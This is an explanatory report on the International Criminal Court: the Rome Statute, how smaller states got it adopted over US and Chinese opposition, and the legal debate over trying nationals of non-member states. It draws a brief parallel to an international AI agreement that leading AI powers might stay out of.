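# The International Criminal Court as a treaty made without the superpowers, and what it implies for an AI agreement

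## What is the International Criminal Court, and what does its treaty say?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. It was established by a treaty, the Rome Statute, which a United Nations conference adopted on 17 July 1998. The treaty entered into force on 1 July 2002. At the end of November 2026 the Court had 125 member states, which did not include the United States, China or Russia.

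The Court can nonetheless try citizens of those three countries in some circumstances, most importantly when the alleged crime took place on a member's territory. The United States has objected to this rule since 1998, and on 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the whole Court. According to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), a briefing for the members' annual meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the sanctions aimed to shield US nationals from investigation and prosecution. The dispute depends on a little treaty law and a few articles of the Statute.

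### How a treaty binds a state

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First its representative signs, which for most large treaties signals an intention to join but does not yet make the state a party. Then the state ratifies the treaty. After obtaining any approval its constitution requires (in the United States, a Senate vote), the government deposits a formal document of consent with the depositary, who keeps the treaty's official records. The depositary for the Rome Statute is the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not sign during the signature period can join in one step, by accession. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, ratification and accession both establish a state's consent to be bound.

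A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a lighter duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It must not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States and Russia both later sent the UN letters saying that they did not intend to join the court's treaty.

The Rome Statute needed the consent of 60 states to enter into force. The depositary's status list, the United Nations' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, shows 56 ratifications and accessions by the start of April 2002. Ten more states deposited theirs together on 11 April, and the Statute entered into force on 1 July. The Court has no jurisdiction over crimes committed before that date. For a state that joined later, jurisdiction begins when the Statute takes effect for that state, unless it agrees to an earlier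 date.

The general rule, in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights "for a third State without its consent" (United Nations, 1980). A third state is any state that is not a party to the treaty. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. So the Rome Statute cannot, by itself, oblige the United States to arrest a suspect, hand over documents or pay into the Court's budget. Whether trying an American citizen imposes anything on the United States as a state is a separate question, which lawyers have disputed since the Rome conference.

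### The crimes and the people who try them

The ICC tries only individuals and cannot convict or fine a government. States sue one another at a different court in The Hague, the International Court of Justice. Article 27 makes official capacity irrelevant to criminal responsibility, so high office does not protect a defendant. The former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte went on trial on 30 November 2026, and warrants are outstanding for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

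Each of the four crimes has a threshold meant to exclude ordinary offences. In the consolidated text from the International Criminal Court (2021), genocide means killing, or one of four other listed acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part. A crime against humanity is an act such as murder, torture or deportation, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack must follow a state's or an organisation's policy, and the perpetrator must know of the attack. War crimes are grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions and other serious violations of the laws of war. Aggression, which roughly means that a state's leaders wage an illegal war, was on the list from the start, but the members did not agree on a definition until 2010.

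Article 8 gives the Court jurisdiction over war crimes "in particular when" they form part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale pattern. This phrase sets a priority but does not exclude isolated crimes, although the separate requirement that a case be grave enough may exclude them in practice. In *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court*, Scharf (1998), a law professor who had worked on the project at the US State Department, described the article to American readers more narrowly than its text supports. He read it as covering only serious war crimes that represent a policy or plan, so that random acts by peacekeepers would fall outside it.

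The Prosecutor, who heads an independent office, conducts investigations. A member state or the UN Security Council may ask the Prosecutor to look into a situation (the Statute's word for a conflict or a series of events, as opposed to a case against a named person). The Prosecutor may also act without such a request, on information from victims, organisations or governments, but must then persuade a Pre-Trial Chamber of three judges that there is a reasonable basis to proceed. Judges also issue arrest warrants, decide whether the charges justify a trial, conduct trials and hear appeals. Another organ, the Registry, handles administration.

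The member states meet once a year as the Assembly of States Parties to elect judges, set the budget and adopt amendments. Amnesty International's *Assembly of States Parties must oppose, not appease, US sanctions* (2025) calls the Assembly the Court's "management oversight and legislative body". The Assembly has no say in whether a defendant is guilty. According to The Independent's *What to know about the International Criminal Court* (2025), officials asked the members for 195 million euros to run the Court in 2026.

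The Court has no police force. It can issue a warrant, but national authorities have to make the arrest. Because the Statute calls for the accused to be present at trial, a suspect who avoids arrest is normally not tried. Members have a legal duty to cooperate, but they do not always do so. Tajikistan, which was a member at the time and still is, did not arrest Putin when he visited. According to Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026), a Pre-Trial Chamber found in March 2026 that the Tajik authorities had failed to comply with the request to arrest and surrender him, and the Court's Presidency passed that finding to the Assembly in May. Non-members have no duty to cooperate unless they accept one or the Security Council imposes one.

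### Complementarity: national courts come first

The ICC is a court of last resort. Under the rule of complementarity, in Article 17, it must reject a case if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated it and decided not to prosecute. The exception is when that state is unwilling or unable to genuinely investigate or prosecute. A state is unwilling if its proceedings are meant to shield the suspect or are unjustifiably delayed, or if its courts are not independent or impartial. It is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it cannot obtain the accused or the evidence.

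Article 18 sets deadlines for this. Before investigating at a member's request or on their own initiative, the Prosecutor must notify all members and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction. A state then has one month to reply that it is investigating the matter itself. If it asks the Prosecutor to leave the investigation to it, the Prosecutor must do so unless the Pre-Trial Chamber authorises the Prosecutor to investigate. The Prosecutor may review the matter after six months. Either the state or the Prosecutor can appeal the Chamber's ruling.

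These rules apply whether or not a state is a member. The United States could keep a case against an American soldier out of the ICC by investigating it properly at home, and Scharf records that American negotiators insisted on the notification procedure for that purpose. The drawback for Washington is that the ICC's own judges decide if the Prosecutor and the home state disagree about whether a national investigation is genuine.

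### The routes to jurisdiction

Articles 12 and 13 set out who can set an investigation in motion and when the Court has jurisdiction over a crime. When a member state or the Prosecutor sets it in motion, the crime must have taken place on the territory of a consenting state (or on board its ship or aircraft), or the accused must be a national of one. A state consents by becoming a member or by lodging a declaration that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over the crime in question. Neither condition applies when the Security Council refers a situation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all states.

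| Accused and place of the crime | Genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes | Aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Member's national, on a member's territory | Yes | Possible, subject to extra conditions and opt-outs |
| Member's national, on a non-member's territory | Yes | No |
| Non-member's national, on a member's territory | Yes | No |
| Non-member's national, on a non-member's territory | No | No |
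| The same, but one of those two states has lodged a declaration | Yes, for the crimes it covers | No |
| Anyone, anywhere, after a Security Council referral | Yes | Yes |

The United States has fought the rule in the third row. Afghanistan acceded in February 2003, so the Court would have jurisdiction over an American soldier who tortured a prisoner there after the Statute took effect for Afghanistan, even though the United States never joined. If he did the same in Iraq, which is not a member, the Court would have no jurisdiction over him without a declaration or a referral. It would have jurisdiction over a British soldier who tortured a prisoner in Iraq, because the United Kingdom ratified in 2001 and the Court's jurisdiction covers members' nationals wherever they commit the crime. The right-hand column shows that the members wrote an exemption for non-members into the treaty, but only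 for aggression.

For a small state without allies, the Security Council referral in the bottom row is the widest power. But the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) can each veto a referral, so none will reach them against their will. Under Article 16, the Council can also suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time, but that too takes a resolution, so a single power cannot stop a case alone. Scharf describes this as "collective control", short of the individual veto that the United States had wanted.

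The United States accepted some forms of jurisdiction over non-members. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation in Rome, told a Senate committee on 23 July 1998 that the United States had long supported binding Security Council referrals, so that no "rogue state" could refuse them. He rejected jurisdiction over a non-member's official actions without action by the Council, where the United States has a veto.

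### Who is in and who is out

The United States signed the Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature, but never ratified it. President Bill Clinton said he would not send the treaty to the Senate and did not recommend that his successor do so. He wanted a signatory's influence over how the Court developed, but still objected to its claim of jurisdiction over the personnel of states outside it. On 6 May 2002, the George W. Bush administration informed the UN by letter that the United States did not intend to become a party and had no legal obligations arising from its signature. People often call this "unsigning", but the UN's list of signatories still includes the United States, with the letter in a footnote.

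The Rome conference adopted the treaty by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. Scharf, writing within a month of the vote, lists the seven as the United States, China, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Qatar and Yemen. He puts Russia with the states in favour, though some accounts mistakenly count it among the opponents. The conference kept no official record of each delegation's vote, which is probably why other lists circulate. Russia signed on 13 September 2000 but did not ratify, and on 30 November 2016 the UN received its notice that it would not join. China and India have never signed.

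In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three powers jointly declared that state consent and respect for the immunities of state officials were "of paramount importance", as IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit With Vladimir Putin* reported. The declaration is not binding and does not change the Statute.

The court had 125 members on 30 November 2026, according to the depositary's count as given in Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). The Assembly of States Parties' *The States Parties to the Rome Statute* lists 33 African members, 28 Latin American or Caribbean, 25 from the group of Western European and other states, 20 Eastern European and 19 from Asia and the Pacific. The members include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil and Canada, so it would be wrong to call it a court of small states.

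The number of member states may soon fall. Seven states gave notice of withdrawal in 2026: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan. A notice takes effect only after a year, which for Tajikistan means 20 November 2027, according to the United Nations' depositary notification, *Tajikistan* (2026). If all seven leave and no state joins, 118 members will remain. Some may withdraw their notices before they take effect, as South Africa, the Gambia and Hungary did. Only Burundi and the Philippines have left. A state that leaves must still cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began while it was a member.

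The ICC is relevant to an AI agreement because the United States and China are not members. Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are based in those two countries, and either government, or both, may also stay outside an international agreement on AI. The other states could then bind only the developers on their own soil, which would leave out most of the leading companies, or they could claim authority over a foreign developer because of what its systems do on their territory. The Rome Statute takes the second approach to crimes, and its members have dealt with the consequences for 24 years. The two cases differ in at least one respect, because the ICC must get a suspect into custody before it can try him, whereas an AI company usually wants to sell in the countries that would be making the rules.

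## How did smaller states get the treaty adopted over American and Chinese opposition?

The first full draft of the treaty would have suited the United States and China much better than the text the Rome conference adopted. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts treaties, finished the draft in 1994. That draft gave the Security Council control over most of the court's work. Over the next four years, a group of small and medium-sized states removed most of that control, with help from hundreds of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They also made substantial concessions to win over other governments, including many to the United States, which voted against the treaty.

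### The 1994 draft

Trinidad and Tobago revived the old idea of an international criminal court in 1989, when it asked the UN General Assembly to study one for drug traffickers. *Clinton Administration, 1992–2000* (Jorgensen 2019) describes how American officials under George H. W. Bush kept citing problems with the UN's proposals to stall them. The State Department feared that a court might act against American interests.

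Attitudes to a permanent court changed after the Security Council created temporary tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. The tribunals showed that such a court could work, and they covered only conflicts the Council had picked, so its permanent members faced little risk of their own citizens being tried. The Clinton administration, which took office in 1993, came to favour a permanent court. Scharf quotes Scheffer telling the Senate that it would be available sooner and cost less than a new tribunal for each conflict.

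*Negotiating an Institution for the Twenty-First Century*, a 2001 lecture by Philippe Kirsch and Valerie Oosterveld, compares the Commission's 1994 draft with the final Statute. Kirsch, a Canadian diplomat, had chaired the main negotiating committee in Rome, and Oosterveld had belonged to Canada's delegation. They had a stake in showing how much the text had improved, but the differences are clearly large. Under the draft, a state that joined would automatically accept the court's jurisdiction only for genocide, and could choose whether to accept it for each of the other crimes. For those crimes, the court needed the consent of the state where the crime took place, the state holding the suspect and any other state that wanted to try him. The prosecutor could not open an investigation on his own initiative.

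The draft also barred the court from prosecuting crimes in any conflict that the Security Council was handling under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, unless the Council gave permission. Any permanent member could block such a prosecution by vetoing the permission.

### A treaty, a date and a group of states

The General Assembly sent the draft to a committee in 1995 and then to a Preparatory Committee, which met six times between March 1996 and April 1998. Governments decided early on to create the court by a separate treaty instead of amending the UN Charter. This mattered a great deal because any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked an amendment by refusing to ratify it, while states that wanted a treaty could go ahead without them.

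These states began working together as the Like-Minded Group in the General Assembly's legal committee in the autumn of 1995. *Extending Enforcement*, Welch and Watkins's 2011 history of the NGO campaign, counts ten to fifteen members in the group's first months and 62 by the Rome conference. Argentina, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway were the most active. Many southern African and Caribbean countries joined, as did every member of the European Union except France. The group's mix of rich and poor countries weakened the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, because many of the Movement's members now negotiated with the Like-Minded Group.

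The group wanted broad definitions of the crimes, an independent prosecutor and, before anything else, a fixed date for a final conference. Without a deadline, the General Assembly could have discussed the draft for years, which would have suited those who did not want a court. In December 1997 the Assembly set the conference for 15 June to 17 July 1998.

By then the group also had a proposal for limiting the Security Council's power over the court. The Commission's draft required the Council's agreement before the court could act on a conflict the Council was handling. In August 1997 Lionel Yee, a young government lawyer from Singapore, suggested that the court be free to act unless the Council agreed to stop it, which it could do for only twelve months at a time. A single veto would then let a case proceed instead of keeping the court out.

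Britain accepted this in December 1997 and joined the Like-Minded Group, the only permanent member to do so. Welch and Watkins attribute the change to Labour's election victory that May, Foreign Secretary Robin Cook's wish for an "ethical dimension" in foreign policy, and pressure from European partners and British NGOs. But in late June 1998 the British delegation again argued for Council control over cases and did not support an independent prosecutor.

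Accounts differ on how united the Security Council's five permanent members had been. Jorgensen describes a loose coalition for much of the negotiations, while Welch and Watkins say that the five did not coordinate their policies. They probably shared little beyond a dislike of broad jurisdiction. Once Britain changed its position, the United States could no longer present Council control as a common demand of the five.

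### What the NGOs did

About two dozen NGOs, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, met in New York on 10 February 1995 at the invitation of William Pace of the World Federalist Movement, a small organisation that campaigns for stronger global institutions. They formed the Coalition for the International Criminal Court (the NGO Coalition). Organisations could join by endorsing the aim of a fair, effective and independent court. The NGO Coalition took no common position on matters that divided its members, such as the crime of aggression. By July 1998 it had more than 800 members.

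Pace later estimated that over 90 per cent of the coalition's work consisted of services to its members, governments and the UN, and the rest was advocacy on particular issues. Small delegations in Rome clearly needed such services. About fifty delegations, mainly from developing countries, had attended none of the preparatory meetings. They arrived to find a draft with at least 1,700 passages in square brackets, each marking a point still in dispute, and several negotiating sessions going on at once. A delegation of two or three diplomats could not follow all of this.

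The NGO Coalition set up a dozen teams, each following one part of the draft, and small delegations relied on the teams' reports. The Coalition also supplied some governments with experts and interns, held regular press briefings and met the conference chair every week. The World Federalist Movement raised the money to bring more than sixty experts to Rome, many of them from poorer countries. Its delegation was larger than any government's.

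The NGO Coalition also used the speeches to tally where each government stood on the main disputes. It circulated the totals, partly through a daily conference newspaper called Terra Viva. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch told Welch and Watkins that about 79 per cent of states favoured the stronger options, and that many delegations faxed the figures to their capitals to persuade senior officials. A small state under pressure from Washington could see from the totals that many others shared its position.

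It is hard to know how much the counting changed. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the campaign's own leaders, who had an incentive to think it decisive. The NGO Coalition was not a neutral observer either, since the European Commission helped fund it and like-minded governments later did too. The help to small delegations is the most believable part of the story, because many governments had missed the preparatory meetings and had few people to send.

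### Whose consent should the court need?

The most difficult question in Rome was which states had to accept the court's authority before it could try someone without a Security Council referral. Germany proposed universal jurisdiction, under which the court could try a suspect of any nationality for a crime committed anywhere. South Korea proposed giving the court jurisdiction if any one of four states had accepted its authority: the state where the crime took place, the suspect's own state, the victim's state or the state holding the suspect.

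The United States wanted the suspect's state to have a say in every case. Scheffer told the Senate that his delegation had first sought to require that both that state and the state where the crime took place be members of the court. Its fallback was to require only the consent of the suspect's state.

The table shows what each proposal would have meant for a suspect whose own state had not joined, assuming no state had accepted jurisdiction by declaration and the Security Council had made no referral.

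| Crime by a non-member's national | Germany | South Korea | Final text | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a member's territory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In his own country, against a member's citizens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| In his own country, against its own people, followed by arrest in a member state | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Most delegations preferred the Korean proposal. Kaul, in *The Continuing Struggle on the Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, a German article from 2001, says that it would presumably have settled the matter if the five permanent members had not all opposed it. Kirsch and Oosterveld are a little more guarded and report wide support but also strong opposition from states that wanted a much shorter list. The Bureau, a small group of conference officers under Kirsch, dropped the victim's state and the state holding the suspect. It kept the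 other two links, which are the traditional grounds for criminal jurisdiction. (Whether states may use them to create a court with power over a non-member's citizens is the subject of the next section.)

Kaul considers the most serious gap in Article 12 to be that the Court cannot act on the consent of the state holding the suspect. Suppose a government outside the treaty massacres part of its own population, and one of the responsible generals later travels to a member state for medical treatment. The Court could have tried him under the Korean proposal, but under the Statute it needs a Security Council referral or the consent of his own state. Civil wars are now the most common kind of conflict, so the gap covers a large share of the crimes that governments wanted a court to try.

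The American delegation had a large part in this result and gained some protection from it. An American who commits a war crime in Iraq, which is not a member, stays outside the Court's jurisdiction even if German police later arrest him. But the cut did not remove Washington's main worry, because American troops often serve on the territory of members, where the Court still has jurisdiction over them.

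The majority would not give up the territorial link as well. Soldiers and officials commit most of the crimes in the Statute, and Kirsch and Oosterveld point out that a blanket exception for them would have exempted most offenders. Under the American rule, an army from a non-member could have invaded a member and committed atrocities there, and the Court could not have tried any of its commanders without their government's consent.

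### The concessions, and what they bought

Kirsch and the Bureau wanted to avoid both a weak court that no state would oppose and a strong one that only a handful of governments would join. To widen support, they offered a series of concessions, most of them aimed at specific governments.

The permanent members got a version of Singapore's proposal in Article 16, which lets the Security Council suspend cases. France was still hesitating when the conference opened, and on 18 June it warned that a court free of the veto would become a political forum.

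Negotiators added Article 124 near the end of the conference. It allowed a state that joined to refuse the Court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. France used it when ratifying the treaty in 2000. Many supporters of the Court disliked the article. A government that meant to stay out of the treaty gained nothing from it.

Complementarity reassured many governments. The Americans had insisted on its notification procedure. They also benefited from Article 98, under which the Court may not ask a state to hand over a suspect if that would break certain agreements with another state, such as status-of-forces agreements, which set out who may try soldiers stationed abroad. In June 2000 the commission drafting the Court's procedural rules added a rule on such agreements, again to accommodate the United States. Washington later relied on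 Article 98 for its bilateral immunity agreements.

The delegates also compromised on weapons and aggression. They left nuclear weapons off the list of prohibited weapons, and in the dispute that followed, chemical and biological weapons stayed off it too. Many non-aligned states wanted the treaty to cover aggression, but the delegates could not agree on how to define it or on the Security Council's role, so they named it as a crime and left the definition for later.

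Scharf credits the safeguards with winning the votes of Britain, France and Russia, and Jorgensen likewise says that France and Russia decided to support the treaty after last-minute concessions. The concessions led France to join the court, but they gained little from Russia beyond its vote, because it never ratified the treaty.

Concessions to the United States did not win its vote. Six days after the conference, Scheffer gave the Senate a long list of what his delegation had achieved, including the priority of national courts, the Council's power to halt a case, protection for national security information and rights for defendants. Kaul thinks the American delegation may have been the most successful one in Rome. Many states had accepted its restrictive proposals because they regarded eventual American acceptance of the treaty as extremely important. Those restrictions stayed in the Statute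 after the United States voted against it.

American threats achieved even less. Senator Jesse Helms asked Scheffer about news reports that Defense Secretary William Cohen had threatened to withdraw US forces from allied countries that did not support the American position. Scheffer answered that the US side had raised that possibility with several governments. According to Scharf, nearly all of America's allies voted for the treaty anyway.

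### The last day

A week before the conference had to end, the delegates had still not settled the most disputed articles. The Bureau had circulated a discussion paper on 6 July and a fuller proposal on 10 July, according to the document list in *The Birth of the International Criminal Court* (2016), an article written for a 1998 yearbook. Kirsch also met key governments privately, but they showed little flexibility, and he concluded that they would settle the main disputes only as part of a package. On the night of 16 July, the day before the deadline, the Bureau released a complete text for delegates to accept or reject as a whole.

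Almost every government disliked something in the package. If the delegates voted on one amendment, other governments would demand votes on theirs, and the agreement might collapse. Norway, a leading member of the Like-Minded Group, therefore planned to respond to amendments with a no-action motion, a procedural request that the meeting not consider a proposal. A delegation that sympathised with an amendment could support the motion to protect the package, without voting against the amendment's substance.

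The Committee of the Whole, in which all the states negotiated the text, met on the evening of 17 July. India proposed to make the use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a war crime, and to remove the Security Council's role from the treaty. Norway, supported by Chile and Malawi, moved that the committee take no action on these proposals. The motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions.

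The United States then proposed its own amendment, which would have required the Court to get a state's consent before acting against that state's officials or agents. Norway repeated its motion, this time with Sweden and Denmark, and won by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. Welch and Watkins give this result as 120 to 7, but that was the later vote on the whole treaty, in the final plenary session. The Americans asked the conference not to record names in that vote. Only the United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against the treaty, so the other four names on Scharf's list are an inference.

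The two defeated amendments also show why the opponents never formed a bloc. India wanted to remove the Security Council from the treaty, and the United States wanted to give it more control. Arab governments had different complaints, including jurisdiction over civil wars and the absence of head-of-state immunity. Kirsch and Oosterveld observe that the sponsors of the two amendments shared a preference for either a court with narrow powers or no court. They had no rival text they could agree on.

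### What the United States and China objected to

Scheffer stated the American objection most directly in October 1998, in a speech to the General Assembly's legal committee. He said his government's "fundamental concern" was that the Court could claim jurisdiction over the nationals of non-members without a Security Council referral. In practice, the administration feared that a prosecutor might single out American soldiers. Other countries expect the United States to send troops to stop wars and massacres, so more of its personnel serve in places where someone might accuse them of a crime.

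Kaul finds this fear exaggerated, because of complementarity. In his view, Washington wanted a complete exemption from even a theoretical risk. He is right that the risk of an American standing trial was small, but complementarity offers little reassurance to a government that does not trust the Court's judges.

In explaining its vote, China's delegation also objected to jurisdiction over the citizens of states that had not accepted it, and to a prosecutor who could start an investigation without a request from a state or the Security Council. Like the United States, China has a veto in the Council, so it had an interest in putting the court under the Council's control. Welch and Watkins write that all five permanent members wanted this control. That would include Russia, although it accepted the final text.

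William Schabas, a scholar of international criminal law, has argued that this loss of Council control explains American hostility to the Court. His argument is plausible. Scharf describes the Rome negotiations as a contest between the United States, which sought a court under the Council, and most other countries, which wanted nobody's citizens to be exempt. If the United States had held a veto over every case, it would have had little reason to care about Article 12, because no American could have come before the Court without its agreement.

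However, the amendment that the United States proposed on the last day would have protected officials and soldiers whose own governments did not consent to a case, but otherwise left the prosecutor free to open investigations without the Council. By then Scheffer's delegation had secured Article 16, which he counted as a success. The theory also fits Britain and France badly, because they lost the same power over the Court's cases as the United States did, and both joined.

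The better explanation is that the United States mainly wanted to keep its own people outside the Court's jurisdiction, and Council control was one way to do it. Jorgensen argues more broadly that American officials wanted the law to recognise their country's exceptional responsibilities and power, and resisted a court that treated all states as equals. That motive would be consistent with demands for both Council control and an exemption, so it is hard to tell from the events in Rome whether he is right.

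### From the vote to sixty ratifications

Right after the Rome conference, many people predicted that the 60 ratifications would take ten or fifteen years. Most governments had to change their criminal law before they could join, and many had to amend their constitutions, for instance because they gave leaders immunity or forbade extraditing citizens. By March 2000, almost two years after the conference, only seven states had ratified.

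Meanwhile, the United States tried to get Article 12 changed. Scheffer had told the Senate that the Law of the Sea Convention might serve as a model. The United States refused to sign that treaty in 1982 because of its rules on mining the seabed, and in 1994 the other states revised the rules to meet American objections. Scheffer's delegation took part in the commission drafting the Court's rules, and in 1999 it lobbied other governments one at a time for a similar concession.

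The Like-Minded Group refused to reopen the Statute. On 26 February 1999, chaired by Australia, it adopted five working principles, including "to fully safeguard the integrity of the Statute". Kaul reads this as a mutual pledge to allow no changes that would further weaken the Court. The pledge still allowed some concessions to the United States, such as the rule on status-of-forces agreements, but Article 12 did not change.

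The treaty became more popular as it became more likely to take effect. Some governments that had abstained in Rome, or even voted no, later signed it. By the signing deadline at the end of 2000, 139 states had signed, 19 more than had voted for it in Rome. Kirsch and Oosterveld count 36 ratifications by the middle of 2001, and the treaty passed 60 ratifications just under three years and nine months after the Rome vote.

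The coalition owed much of its success to the possibility of a vote. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Diplomats usually try for consensus first, and Kirsch did so until the last night. If the conference had required consensus, the United States or China could have stopped the treaty alone. Instead, 127 states voted yes or no, so the opponents needed 43 votes to block it, and only seven states voted against.

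A sympathetic chair helped to produce that majority. Kirsch and his predecessor, Adriaan Bos, came from two of the group's most active members, Canada and the Netherlands. They appointed like-minded delegates to coordinate many of the talks on particular articles. A Finn handled jurisdiction, a Chilean the Security Council and a Brazilian the prosecutor. Opponents coordinated some talks too, with the United States handling the part on enforcement and an Indian the parts on financing and the Assembly. But Kirsch's Bureau wrote the final compromise and decided when to release it, which left the opponents one day to organise against it.

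The majority had also written a treaty that could enter into force without its opponents. The Rome Statute needed 60 ratifications, a threshold that Scheffer had listed among his delegation's achievements, and they could come from any states. By contrast, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including the United States and China, have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

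## Can a treaty give a court power over citizens of states that never joined?

A treaty can probably give a court power over an ordinary soldier from a non-member state if he committed the crime on a member's territory. The legal reasoning for this is good and some state practice supports it, although the International Court of Justice has never ruled on the question. The law is much less settled for a serving president or prime minister.

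Suppose a soldier from N, a state outside the ICC, shoots a prisoner while on duty in P, a member state. N insists that the shooting was lawful and will not investigate. P's police do nothing either, so complementarity does not bar the case. Article 12 of the Rome Statute gives the Court jurisdiction because the crime took place in P. N's lawyers would have to argue that P and the other members had no right to agree on such a rule without N.

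### The American argument

Scheffer set out the legal objection at length in a speech in March 1999. He drew on a draft by Madeline Morris, a law professor at Duke University. Morris (2001), in *High Crimes and Misconceptions*, later published the finished article. Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. A treaty cannot impose anything on a state that has not consented to it.
2. When a soldier carries out his government's policy, a court that tries him also passes judgment on his government.
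3. Governments submit to international courts only by consent.
4. P cannot consent on N's behalf, and it cannot transfer its own right to try the soldier to an international court.

Nobody disputes the rule about treaties, so the argument depends on showing that the trial of one soldier affects N as a state. Morris tries to show this by separating two kinds of case. If the soldier shot the prisoner to steal his money, the judges would only have to decide whether he was guilty. But suppose N's standing orders told him to shoot anyone who tried to escape, and N considered those orders lawful. The judges would then have to decide whether the orders broke the laws of war. Morris thinks the Statute's drafters designed a court for criminals and did not take enough account of cases that are really disputes between governments.

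Governments have reasons to keep such disputes out of court. Morris points out that negotiators can compromise or leave a quarrel unresolved, whereas judges usually declare a winner. A judgment also creates a precedent, and a finding of war crimes damages a government's standing. The states that set up the International Court of Justice and the World Trade Organization's dispute system therefore kept a good deal of control over which cases those bodies could hear.

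Scharf (2001), in *The ICC's Jurisdiction over the Nationals of Non-Party States*, rejects the American argument but gives a good example of what worried Washington. In August 1998 the United States bombed the Al Shiffa factory in Sudan, which American officials described as a chemical weapons plant linked to Osama bin Laden. According to Scharf, the factory turned out to make ordinary medicines, and Sudan's president called for the prosecution of the officials responsible. If the ICC had existed and Sudan had accepted its jurisdiction, the Prosecutor could have investigated everyone who ordered the strike, including the American president. A trial of any of them would have been about a decision of the US government.

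Morris's example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Lawyers from several countries asked the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to charge NATO officials with war crimes. Morris used this to argue that a prosecutor need not be malicious to open a case against a law-abiding state. The prosecutor decided in June 2000 not to open an investigation. Her decision suggests that the risk to Americans was small, but Morris objected to a prosecutor having that choice at all.

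### The reply

P's own courts could try the soldier, because a state may prosecute anyone for a crime on its soil. The United States routinely prosecutes foreigners this way without asking their governments. If N has no right to stop a trial in P, P takes no right from N by letting the ICC hold the trial instead, and N acquires no duty. Scharf makes this argument, as did Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor of international law, in a 2003 article.

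Wheeler (2024), in *Strange Bedfellows*, adds that the soldier cannot invoke Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties because it protects states, not individuals. He also calls it "hubristic" for the United States to rely on a convention it never ratified. The second point is weak because the rule in Article 34 is also customary law (unwritten law that states create by following a practice they consider binding), which the United States can rely on without ratifying the convention.

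Scharf warns that the American objection would also hurt American prosecutors. Several treaties against terrorism let a member try a suspect whose own country has not joined. In 1987 American agents arrested Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese hijacker, in the Mediterranean. An American court later convicted him of hostage-taking under a law that implemented a treaty Lebanon had not joined at the time. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that American practice contradicts the objection.

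Morris could answer that a national court tried Yunis, and that she objects to an international one. The difference is real, but it leaves the American case depending almost entirely on the claim that P cannot pass its power on. The Clinton administration seems to have had doubts. Scharf notes that its October 1999 statement to the UN General Assembly dropped the legal claim and gave only practical reasons for exempting Americans. Later administrations returned to the legal claim. Sadat (2024), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, describes it as the official American position for a long time, at least until Russia invaded Ukraine.

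### Can P pass its power to an international court?

Morris concedes that customary law allows P to try the soldier, but she argues that states accepted this custom with national courts in mind. In her view, they never agreed that P could hand a foreigner to an international court, whose verdicts carry more political weight and leave less room for a diplomatic settlement.

Scharf thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He relies on a 1927 case about a French steamer, the Lotus, that had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing several Turkish citizens. When the Lotus reached a Turkish port, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled that France had to find a rule that forbade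 it. On this reasoning, P and the other members could set up the ICC unless N can name a rule against it.

Morris replies that lawyers read too much into the Lotus case. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided it. They also took care to show that Turkey's claim resembled a kind of jurisdiction states already accepted, which would have been pointless if anything not forbidden were lawful. She is right that a claim to jurisdiction is not lawful just because it is new and nobody has had time to object. But she concedes that the burden of proof falls on the objecting state, so N would need a better argument than the lack of a precedent.

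Both sides have little precedent to rely on. A 1972 European convention lets one state ask another to take over a prosecution, and its text does not require the consent of the accused's own country. Morris asked a Council of Europe official and reported that no state had ever used the convention to transfer the prosecution of a non-member's citizen without that government's consent. Scharf asked André Klip, who had helped draft the official commentary on the convention, and Klip said that cases without the home state's consent were "not unheard of" but that nobody had kept statistics. Neither Morris nor Scharf cites an actual case.

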